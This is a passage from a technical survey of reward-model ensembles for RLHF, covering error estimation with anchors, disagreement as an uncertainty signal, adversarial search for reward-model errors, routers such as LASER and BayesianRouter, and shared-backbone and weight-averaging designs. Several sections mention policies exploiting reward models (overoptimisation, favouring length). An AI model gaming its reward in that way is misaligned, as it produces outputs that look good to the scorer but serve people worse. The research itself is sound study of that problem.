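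Afrin and Shihab correct for noise in the anchor by using two anchors. A developer measures the average score's error against each anchor and calculates the covariance of the two sets of measurements. If each anchor's noise is independent of the other's and of the members' errors, only the real error contributes to the covariance. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, they raised the variance of the anchors' noise from 0 to 1. The single-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

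Finding two suitable anchors for real responses was much harder. Afrin and Shihab tried a reward model from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures that each equal true quality plus independent noise should correlate positively, so the models did not meet that condition on open-ended prompts. They were also only slightly more accurate than the ensemble they were meant to check. On mathematics problems with at least one correct candidate, they ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time, against 62% for the ensemble.

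For mathematics, a program that checks the final answer can serve as a noise-free reference. Afrin and Shihab combined one with a reward model and used 80 problems to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the ensemble's error variance. The limit was too loose to be useful because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

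An earlier audit compared ensembles of different sizes, using a single Llama-family reward model as the anchor. When one evaluator chose the best of 32 responses, it overrated its choice by 1.19 points for one policy and 1.27 for another. With four evaluators from three model families, these figures fell to 0.80 and 0.69. The quality lost by not choosing the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first policy and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Measured against this one noisy anchor, the larger ensemble reduced overrating more than it improved the choice of response.

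### How well disagreement predicts mistakes

Low disagreement can hide a shared error, but high disagreement might still be a sign that the average is wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on comparisons of summaries. They fine-tuned each member from the same pretrained language model, using a random half of the comparisons and different starting values for the final layer.

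Gleave and Irving trained a reward model, the oracle, to supply the labels for a new ensemble, so that they would know the correct probabilities exactly. They compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with the distance between its prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect indicator and 0 for a useless one, was at most 0.36. Adding members or using larger language models raised it modestly. Training members on random halves of the data also seemed to raise it, but by less than the margin of error.

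Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble whose overall confidence was well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to where more data would help. They suspect the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model.

Formenti and colleagues trained five models on more distinct data, giving each a separate set of UltraFeedback prompts with about 10,000 comparisons. These are preference models, which take two responses and return the probability that the first is better. The models also differed in random seed, but all five started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied all the labels. The test used 37,614 comparisons on new prompts from the same dataset, so it did not include out-of-distribution prompts.

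Formenti and colleagues divided the test comparisons into tenths by how much the ensemble members disagreed. The ensemble's average prediction matched the label 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. Disagreement identified wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.670, which means that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

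A simpler signal, how close the average prediction was to 50%, worked better, with an AUROC of 0.707. Among the tenth of comparisons it flagged most strongly, 47.5% of predictions were wrong, against 40.6% for disagreement and 24.3% overall. The two signals overlap because the sigmoid is steepest at 50%, so a given spread in the underlying scores produces about eight times as much variance in the probabilities near 50% as near 90%. Disagreement may therefore have partly detected close calls, which a single model can also flag.

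The average of the five models was 75.7% accurate, compared with 74.1% to 75.2% for the individual models. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been common to several members, despite the separate prompts. Because all five learned from the same labeller, the experiment does not show how disagreement behaves when labelling standards differ.

### Choosing comparisons to label

If disagreement shows where data is lacking, labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement should teach a reward model more than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving tested this with a budget of 4,096 human labels. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one, using one of four methods:

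- choosing at random;
- choosing the comparison with the predicted probability closest to 50%;
- choosing the comparison with the most disagreement;
- picking a random member and choosing the comparison that this member scored highest.

No method significantly outperformed random choice over five training runs.

Gleave and Irving offer one explanation for the failure of the 50% method. Annotators disagree much more about some pairs of summaries than others, and a probability near 50% often means that the labels for a pair are nearly random, so another label teaches the model little. Disagreement between members should avoid this problem only if it measures missing knowledge well, and its low correlation with the oracle suggests that it did not.

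In simulated robotics and Atari games, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of tasks. Gleave and Irving note that most earlier successes used models trained from scratch, which can differ more from each other than copies of one language model do. *RewardUQ* cites newer work suggesting that uncertainty estimates can reduce labelling costs, so the 2022 result should not settle the question for current methods.

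In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab tested whether training on the prompts with the most disagreement improves a policy. They used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on either those prompts or a random selection of the same size, then scored the resulting policies on 120 prompts with a separate reward model. In three pairs of training runs, choosing by disagreement improved the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average improvement runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot is inconclusive. The training labels came from the ensemble's own average score, so they would repeat any error its members shared, whichever prompts were selected.

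### Searching for a reward model's errors

Formenti and colleagues trained two policies to generate new comparisons instead of choosing from existing ones. The Leader answers a prompt. The Follower sees this answer and writes an alternative that makes the five preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. Training rewards the Leader for answers that keep disagreement low, so the Follower cannot rely on one fixed weakness in the Leader's writing. The researchers used disagreement as the target, even though closeness to 50% detected errors better, because a Follower could reach exactly 50% by copying the Leader's answer.

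On new prompts, training raised the average disagreement from 0.0051 to 0.0139. Formenti and colleagues flagged pairs whose disagreement exceeded a threshold reached by 10% of the untrained policies' pairs. Among the trained policies' pairs, 33.7% exceeded it. They then checked 1,600 pairs from each pair of policies by asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 11 votes on each.

| Result | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
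|---|---|---|
| All pairs that the ensemble judged wrongly | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Pairs both flagged and judged wrongly | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Flagged and wrong, with over 80% of votes on one side | 2.6% | 7.0% |

The search more than doubled the number of flagged errors per generated pair. But only 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged pairs were errors, compared with 34.3% of all the untrained policies' pairs. With a fixed labelling budget, a developer would have found more errors by labelling the untrained policies' pairs at random, although many of those may have been near-ties of little value for training. Optimising for disagreement seems to have produced many pairs on which the members disagreed but their average was right.

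About half of the trained policies' errors were below the threshold, so this method would not have sent them to an annotator. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unknown how much doing so would have helped.

### When members disagree because people do

Members of a mixed-data ensemble can disagree even if each has learned its own dataset perfectly, because the datasets' annotators valued different things. More data would reduce the uncertainty in each member's scores but would not remove this disagreement.

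*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats this kind of disagreement as something an ensemble should reproduce. It measures error as the average squared difference between the weighted share of members that prefer a response and the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a single model that always votes for A has an error of 0.4² = 0.16, while an ensemble that matches the split has an error of zero even though its members disagree.

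Annotators disagree considerably more in some datasets than in others. Of the paper's four datasets, MultiPref had an average majority of 63% of annotators, and a set of Reddit summaries had one of 84%. The members trained on the Reddit data also ranked new responses most similarly. All the members of each ensemble learned from one dataset, so the paper shows that an ensemble can represent differing preferences, but not that this requires separate datasets.

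The members do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people either, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where half the people rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet half of the second population puts B first, while nobody in the first population does.

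A developer could train several members on each dataset, using different random seeds, to separate disagreement caused by missing data from disagreement caused by differing preferences. Suppose three members trained on helpfulness score a full answer above a refusal by 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2 points, while three trained on harmlessness score it below the refusal by 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 points. The variance over all six differences is about 2.27, but the average variance within a dataset is only about 0.02. A developer who penalized the total variance would treat this comparison as highly uncertain, although members trained on the same dataset nearly agree.

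Training several seeds on each dataset does not always show why models trained on different datasets disagree. A large gap between their scores may mean that the datasets' annotators valued different things, or that one dataset contained nothing like the prompt and every model trained on it made the same wrong guess. Asking annotators to label the same responses under both datasets' instructions would distinguish these explanations.

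### Uncertainty from a single model

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one, so researchers have tried to get an uncertainty estimate from a single model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model called PURM to return a mean score and a standard deviation for each response. PURM predicts the preference between two responses by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the score distributions that these numbers define.

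A wider spread in the score difference pulls the predicted preference towards 50%. If the mean scores differ by 2 points, the ordinary formula gives an 88% preference. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction falls to about 78%. Moving the prediction towards 50% increases the training loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong, so training widens the spread on comparisons the model tends to get wrong.

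Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a response's range of possible scores overlaps with those of other responses, rather than by the standard deviation itself. They calculate each overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the average. During policy training, they subtract ten times this average from the mean score.

The experiments compared PURM with ensembles of five ordinary reward models. All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same four preference datasets, so the ensembles were same-data ensembles. The accuracy figures below come from RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons. The win rates are the highest that a 3-billion-parameter policy reached against GPT-4o during reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

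| Reward | RewardBench accuracy | Highest win rate | Training step of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five models, mean − 0.5 × variance | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM was nearly as accurate as the best ensemble and produced a better policy. The ensembles delayed the decline in quality, but two of the three peaked lower than the single ordinary model. The comparison somewhat favours PURM, because Sun and colleagues tried several penalty strengths for it but took the ensemble's penalty strength from earlier work. With no penalty, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, so most of its advantage came from the uncertainty estimate.

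In another test, Sun and colleagues measured average uncertainty on familiar chat data and on five unfamiliar datasets covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was clearly higher on the unfamiliar data, while the ensemble's spread was about the same on all six datasets. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it appears, because the two measures are not equivalent. PURM's measure, overlap, also increases when a model gives all the responses in a dataset similar scores, even if its standard deviations stay the same. Two responses with standard deviations of 1 and means 2 points apart have an overlap of 0.61, which rises to 1 if the means are equal. A reward model that cannot tell Japanese answers apart would therefore seem uncertain. That may be a useful warning, but they did not calculate a similar measure for the ensemble.

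PURM protects against bias in its training labels no better than an ensemble does. If annotators consistently preferred longer answers, the loss favors a narrow spread on long answers, so the model will give them biased rewards with low uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* compares several alternatives that need less compute than full ensembles. One trains many small scoring networks on top of a single language model. Another, the Laplace approximation, trains one model and estimates how far its parameters could change without fitting the data noticeably worse. In the tests, a prediction counts as confident if the plausible ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Confident predictions are rewarded when right and penalised when wrong. Model size and the starting model mattered most. The paper concludes that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling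 than from a general language model. In an ensemble, however, every member would inherit the starting model's errors. Those errors produce no disagreement, and such tests can miss this problem.

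## Can a router choose the right member for each input?

An average gives a reward model trained on summaries as much influence over a programming question as one trained on code. A router instead selects a member or sets each member's weight separately for each input. In theory, weights that depend on an input's source can succeed where every fixed average fails. But in practice a router has to learn how to set the weights from data, and it may be no more reliable than the members themselves on unfamiliar inputs.

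### Selection, weighting and gating

A router that uses hard selection picks one member and ignores the rest. In the earlier example, members trained on code, chat and summaries gave a correct programming answer scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and a vague one 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If the router selects the code member, the correct answer wins by 1.8 points. If it selects the summary member by mistake, the vague answer wins, and no other member can correct the error. Hard selection saves compute because only one reward model has to run, however many the ensemble contains.

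Soft weighting adds up all the members' scores, using weights that depend on the input. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct answer gets 1.6 and the vague one 0.27. Slightly wrong weights do little harm, but every member has to run.

The members can also be components, called experts, inside a single network. A small part of the network, the gate, sets how much each expert contributes. The experts share most of the network's layers, which saves memory, but any error in the shared layers affects every expert.

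Routing brings back the problem of zero points. If a router sends two responses to the same prompt to different members, comparing their scores is meaningless. The router can avoid this by looking only at the prompt, or by choosing one member for each pair of responses. Another solution is to combine probabilities instead of scores, as *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) does with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

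P(A preferred to B) = w_1 × sigmoid(r_1(A) − r_1(B)) + … + w_K × sigmoid(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

When the members' preference probabilities are mixed, each member's zero point cancels, and the sigmoid limits the influence of an overconfident member. Suppose a member with weight 0.7 scores response A 1 point above response B, and a member with weight 0.3 scores B 4 points above A. The weighted sum of scores favours B by half a point, but the mixture gives A a 52% probability of being preferred.

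### One reward model per dataset

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of routing in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*. They trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets, and a router to recognise which dataset a prompt belonged to. All six networks started from the same version of DeBERTa, so the reward models differed in their preference data. They compared this setup with pooled models trained on all five datasets together.

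| Method | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models and a router | 1,110M | 70.03% |
| Pooled model, larger DeBERTa | 435M | 69.72% |
| Pooled model, same DeBERTa | 185M | 69.48% |
| Experts inside one network | 207M | 69.61% |

The router scores 0.31 points higher than the larger pooled model and has well over twice as many parameters. Namgoong and colleagues treat scores less than 2 points apart as statistically similar. Two of the five datasets could hardly have shown a difference, because every method stayed close to chance on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, and exceeded 99% on a dataset of synthetic instructions.

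The practical advantage was easier maintenance. To add a domain, a developer trains one new reward model and retrains the router, which took about a third of the system's total training time. The other members don't need retraining.

All the test sets came from the five training domains, so every test prompt had a member trained on similar data. The router would still assign a prompt from a sixth domain to one of the five members, even though none was trained on similar data. It learned only to tell the datasets apart, not which member transfers best to a new domain.

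### Gates over criteria and tasks

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, whose router weights criteria instead of datasets. A linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, learned from eight datasets. A small network then takes the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. It should put more weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more on correctness when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

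Most of the ratings rose with length, and nonnegative weights would carry this bias into the final score. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. Some of that gain may come from the additional ratings and the ten preference datasets used to train the gate. Without a fixed-weight version for comparison, the gate's own contribution is unknown.

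*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) combines hard selection with experts. A classifier sends each prompt to one of five task models, which cover roleplay, chitchat, text creation and two kinds of question answering. Within each task model, several small add-on modules evaluate separate qualities, such as empathy in roleplay, and a small network combines their outputs into one score.

The evidence for training a separate reward model on each task comes from a preliminary experiment with three tasks. A reward model trained only on roleplay was right on 56.7% of roleplay pairs, compared with 52.0% for one trained on all three tasks. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Models tested on a task they had not trained on scored between 49.8% and 52.4%, so sending a prompt to the wrong specialist would give results little better than chance. The models were small, however, and even the specialists were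 not far above chance.

Most of DMoERM's improvement seems to come from inside the task models. On roleplay, accuracy rose from 56% to 68% when modules for separate qualities were added. A commercial language model supplied the training labels for these modules. In best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, Quan saw overoptimisation of ensembles of five seeds but not of DMoERM. But this test used only roleplay prompts, with the task router switched off, so it provides no evidence about routing between domains.

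### Choosing a member during policy training

A router can also learn while the policy trains. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a bandit problem, in which a learner finds the best of several options by trying them. For every batch of 16 prompts, it picks one reward model to label the policy's responses, trains the policy on those labels with DPO, and scores the choice by the negative of the training loss. To pick a model, it predicts each one's score from the average embedding of the prompts and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried on similar prompts.

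The four members were 7-billion-parameter models from different families. Their preference data overlapped because three had trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows a Llama policy's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks after training with each method.

| Source of labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean of the four scores | 73.65% |
| Router trained on RewardBench | 74.60% |
| Random member for each batch | 74.74% |
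| Top member on the leaderboard | 74.87% |
| Pairs on which members' rankings agree most | 75.41% |
| LASER | 76.32% |

The mean is a weak baseline here because Nguyen and colleagues averaged the members' scores, which were the log probabilities they gave the response, without putting them on a common scale. Using rankings, which don't need a common scale, recovered about two thirds of LASER's advantage over the mean.

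The router trained on RewardBench gives better evidence of how routing performs on unfamiliar data. It learned to predict which member would score the right response above the wrong one by the widest margin, using about 3,000 labelled comparisons. It did no better than picking members at random on the reasoning benchmarks. This may be because the prompts were new, or because the training target was a margin in raw scores, which favours whichever member has the widest scale.

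LASER's own choices carried over better. Nguyen and colleagues froze the router LASER had trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 76.24%, almost the same as with a router trained on those benchmarks. WildChat includes mathematics and factual questions, so the change in data was moderate.

They also tested finished policies on two benchmarks left out of training, CommonsenseQA and MATH. The Llama policy trained with LASER averaged 50.5%, compared with 49.6% for the one trained with the member ranked highest on the leaderboard, and a Mistral policy gained a similar amount. No router runs at that stage, so the result shows that the policy generalised, but not how well LASER would choose members for those prompts. The comparison did not include the ensembles.

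### How BayesianRouter works

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) presents BayesianRouter, which combines a router trained in advance with one that learns during policy training. BayesianRouter chooses among four public reward models built on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The members differ in base model, size and developer, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of their preference data.

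The first step is to record where each member is right. Wu and Lu ran all four members on 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, and scored each member 1 on a pair if it agreed with the annotators and 0 if it didn't.

The offline router learns to predict these records. A language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt with each response and produces two vectors. The router combines their sum and their absolute difference into one vector, h, which is the same whichever response comes first. Each member n has a learned vector of its own, E_n, and its ability score for the pair is the inner product of h and E_n. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, this time with reward models as the competitors. Whenever one member was right about a pair and another was wrong,

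P(member n is the right one) = sigmoid(ability of n − ability of m)

This leaves out pairs that all the members got right or all got wrong, so a second part of the loss trains the router to predict each member's 0 or 1 separately.

The online router takes over during policy training. For each member, it keeps a probability distribution over possible values of the member's vector. When the policy produces a new pair, the router uses Thompson sampling to choose a member. It draws one vector at random from each distribution, takes its inner product with h, and selects the member with the highest result. Suppose one member has an estimated payoff of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The router still selects the second about 31% of the time, because its true payoff could well be higher. If more trials leave the second member's estimate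 at 0.5 but cut its standard deviation to 0.05, the router selects it only 8% of the time. The router therefore keeps testing uncertain members and gradually drops poor ones. By contrast, when Wu and Lu ran LASER, it often settled on a single member after a few batches.

The selected member labels the pair, the policy trains on that label, and the router uses the payoff to narrow its distribution for that member. As in LASER, the payoff is based on the negative DPO loss, which is here compared with the batch average and rescaled to between 0 and 1.

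Finally, the offline results initialize the online router. Both routers multiply h by one vector per member, so Wu and Lu centred each member's initial distribution on E_n and gave it a small variance of 0.02. Without the offline results, the distributions are initially centred on zero with a variance of 1, and the router uses its early batches to identify which members are good.

### Better policies, by a small margin

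The next table compares policies trained on labels from each method. The AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates against the untrained policy, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the others are accuracies. The row for the best single member gives the highest score among the four members in each column.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
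| Majority vote | 60.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 61.74 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Online router only | 60.99 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Offline router only | 61.61 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

Uncertainty weighting here means giving a pair less weight when fewer members agree with the majority. It is a simplified version of the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used.

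BayesianRouter came first on every benchmark, including MT-Bench, which is not in the table. Its lead is modest. On AlpacaEval-2, it beat the best single member by 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a win rate near 63% on 805 prompts. The agreement across benchmarks makes luck alone a less likely explanation, but three of the five scores come from policies trained on the same prompts, so they are not independent tests.

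LASER's poor result contrasts with the better one Nguyen and colleagues reported. The two papers used different members and policies. In the WildChat experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also filled each batch with prompts of a single category, which suits a method that picks one member per batch. In a mixed batch, that member has to label chat, code and mathematics.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

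Policy scores show only indirectly whether the router picks the right member. Wu and Lu also tested the offline router on labelled pairs from the held-out part of HelpSteer3 and from RewardBench 2, which it had not trained on. They kept only the pairs that at least one member judged correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| Method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | RewardBench 2 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
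| Random member | 79.80% | 84.48% |
| Majority vote | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Best single member | 81.43% | 87.65% |
| Offline router | 90.31% | 87.92% |

On familiar pairs, the router closed nearly half of the gap between the best member and a perfect router. On RewardBench 2 it closed about 2% of the gap, getting eight more of the 2,939 pairs right than the best member did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was the best member on both datasets, so a developer who chose it for its HelpSteer3 accuracy would have done almost as well on RewardBench 2 without a router.

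The members had different strengths that a router could exploit. RewardBench 2 divides its pairs into categories, and the Qwen member was the most accurate on mathematics and on following precise instructions, the Gemma member on safety, and the Llama member on factuality and on staying focused on the question. Using the best member for each category would have given about 89.6% accuracy overall. The router beat the best member only on factuality. On precise instructions it scored 65.6%, slightly below the 66.0% for random choice and well below the Qwen member's 70.9%. A larger encoder, with 500 million parameters, raised overall accuracy only to 88.06%.

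The filter also makes every figure in the table look better than it would in use, because it removes the pairs that all four members misjudge, and no choice among the members can correct those errors. Nguyen and colleagues state that LASER likewise needs at least one member to track human judgement on each input.

### Why a router can fail under the same shift as its members

An offline router is a model trained on labelled comparisons. It learns which features of a prompt and its responses predict which member will be right, and like the members, it can learn shortcuts. For example, if the Qwen member was right about most HelpSteer3 pairs containing code, the router may learn to select it whenever the text has code formatting. In a new domain where formatted text is mostly tables, that rule selects the wrong member.

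The members' strengths can shift too. The reward model that best judges short factual answers may be the worst judge of long ones, and a router can't learn this from records of short answers. The problem remains when the router predicts reliability directly. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate classifier for every combination of judge, task and quality criterion to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's. A new task has no such classifier until someone collects expert scores for it.

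A router that picks the wrong member also loses the benefit of averaging. Suppose that for some prompt one of five members is a specialist with an error variance of 0.3, the other four have 1.2 each, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The plain mean has an error variance of 0.59. A router that always picks the specialist achieves 0.3, but one that picks a member at random averages 1.02. A router has to pick the specialist at least 68% of the time to match the mean. The loss from picking at random was smaller on RewardBench 2, where a random member was 1.2 points less accurate than a majority vote.

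Learning online is supposed to solve this by adapting the router to the policy's new responses. Its weakness is the payoff. People don't label the new responses during training, so the payoff is based on the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the policy already favours the response that the selected member preferred. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the loss is 0.69 whichever response the member prefers. Later, the loss is low when the member's label agrees with how the policy has already changed. If the policy has begun to write longer answers because one member overrates length, that member's labels may start to earn higher payoffs.

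Wu and Lu measured how well this signal works by replaying the 2,939 RewardBench 2 pairs as if the policy had written them, then using the pairs' human labels to count how often the selected member was right. Without offline results, the online router's selected member was right on 85.68% of pairs, only 1.2 points better than random choice and 2 points worse than always using the Llama member. Starting the router from the offline results raised this to 88.23%, which is nine more correct pairs than the offline router achieved alone.

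More informative feedback improved Wu and Lu's online router. In one variant, they ran all four members on every pair and rewarded the router when the selected member's loss was no higher than the average of the four. Accuracy rose to 87.72%, but running every member gives up the computational saving that makes hard selection attractive. Nguyen and colleagues tried rewarding LASER for the difference in correctness between the preferred and rejected responses, but average accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 76.2% when they used the training loss. Many pairs contain two right or two wrong answers, so the correctness signal may have been too sparse.

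### A language model as the router

A router with broader knowledge might cope better with new domains than one trained on 50,000 comparisons. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used general language models as routers. The test had 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. For each item, a language model read the prompt, the responses and descriptions of 50 leading reward models, then selected one reward model. An item passed if the selected model gave the good response more than half of the total probability.

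| Method | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random reward model | 78.39% |
| Best single reward model | 87.19% |
| Mean of the top two | 87.44% |
| Mean of all 50 | 51.51% |
| GPT-4o as router | 88.19% |
| GPT-5.1 as router | 90.44% |
| Perfect router | 93.47% |

GPT-5.1 closed about half of the gap between the best reward model and a perfect router, without any training on which members were right. This is the most encouraging result for routing beyond a labelled training set, though the advantage is about 13 items. The descriptions may have helped in a way that would not carry over to a new domain, because developers often advertise their models' benchmark results. GPT-5.1 also read the four responses, and the comparison does not include GPT-5.1 choosing the best one itself. If it could do that about as accurately, the reward models would add little.

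The collapse of the 50-model mean is weak evidence about averaging in general, because Feng and colleagues averaged the models' raw outputs without putting them on a common scale. Averaging can also shrink the differences between responses' scores so much that the best response no longer gets more than half of the probability, even if it still ranks first.

Feng and colleagues trained policies with the full system, which also writes programs that check answers, and tested them on three kinds of benchmark left out of training. A Llama policy improved on all three, but policies trained with a single reward model also improved on some. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 43.2% with the router and to 45.7% with a single reward model that writes critiques. On unseen translations, training with one reward model matched the router's score for overlap with reference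 translations. Because some of the rewards came from programs, these results don't isolate the effect of choosing among reward models.

### When annotators differ within one dataset

Routing may have a clearer purpose when the conflict is between annotators instead of domains. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards for simulated robots from people's comparisons of short movement sequences. Some annotators may care most about a steady gait and others about speed. The model has four experts on top of shared layers, and a gate that weights them separately for each sequence.

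The experts are not assigned to particular annotators, so their specialisation has to emerge during training. This is unstable early on, because an expert that happens to get more weight also learns more and then gets still more weight. Without a countermeasure, the gate ended up using a single expert. Yuan and colleagues prevented this by penalising the squared difference between each expert's average weight and an equal share.

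With labels from 100 annotators, robots trained on the four-expert reward averaged 84.3 points on six walking and running tasks, against 77.4 with one expert. The difference was negligible when the labels came from 10 annotators. The number of comparisons was the same in both cases, so the advantage seems to come from the variety of judgements rather than the extra parameters alone. The single expert did better on two of five tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Yuan and colleagues suggest that annotators largely agreed about what counted as success there.

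The gate's input is only the movement sequence, with no information about who is judging it. The gate can learn that some kinds of movement call for different criteria, but if two annotators disagree about the same sequence, it assigns both the same weights. All the tests used tasks for which the model had training comparisons, so PrefMoE, like most of these routers, has not been tested on a domain absent from the training data of both its experts and its gate.

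## Can the components be joined in a single model?

To average scores, a developer has to run every member on every response. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four small reward models took 4.04 times as long as one model to score a batch. A router that picks one member avoids most of that delay, but the developer still has to store all the members. Other methods reduce both scoring time and storage by combining the members into one network, either by sharing most of their parameters or by averaging them. Most experiments with these methods trained every component on the same preference data, so they mainly test whether the combined network works as well as a full ensemble trained on that data.

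### Several heads on one backbone

A reward model has two parts. The backbone, a large language model, turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, and a small final layer, the head, turns that vector into a score. Members can share the backbone and each have their own head. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of such an ensemble as

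M + k × L

where M is the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in a head and k the number of heads. If the vector has 4,096 entries, ten heads add only about 41,000 parameters to a backbone of several billion. The backbone also has to run only once per response.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three heads on one backbone with three separate reward models, taking the minimum score in both cases. The backbone and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion scored the results. During reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three heads gave better results than the single model and about the same as the three separate ones. They also needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate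 model needed three.

Ahmed and colleagues trained all three heads on the same comparisons and relied on different starting values to make them differ. A shared backbone limits how much the heads can differ, because each one computes a weighted sum of the same numbers. If the backbone gives a true answer and a false one nearly the same vector, every head scores them nearly equally. Averaging the scores of several linear heads gives exactly the score of one head with their averaged weights. After training, separate heads are therefore useful only for combining scores by a rule such as the minimum, or for measuring disagreement.

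Training the heads on different preference data would make them differ more reliably. With a frozen backbone, Bradley-Terry training usually has a single best head for a given dataset, and every head would reach it with long enough training, whatever its starting point. Datasets that reflect different preferences have different best heads. Ahmed and colleagues did not test heads trained on different data, and they suspect that more than about three heads would add more noise than useful variety.

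### Small adapters

Adapters let the members differ inside the backbone as well. The common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter contains about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A developer can therefore store dozens of ensemble members in little more space than one.

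In the 2024 paper on efficient ensembles, each member has its own adapter and head. The researchers first fine-tune the shared backbone on part of the preference data, then train the members from there. Fu and Xue report that these adapter ensembles protected against overoptimisation better than separate heads did. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also builds its ensemble from adapters and uses it to penalise uncertain rewards.

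Adapters save memory but little running time. Because each one changes the vectors inside the backbone, the network must process each response once per member. Adapters would suit a mixed-data ensemble, because a developer could train one on each preference dataset and add another when a new dataset arrives. In the 2024 design, however, the members have the same source of preferences and differ in their adapters and heads.

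### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging leaves only one model to store and run. If φ_1, …, φ_M are the parameters of M trained reward models, the merged model has the parameters

φ = (φ_1 + … + φ_M) / M

Each weight in the merged network is the mean of the members' weights at the same position. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for reward models.

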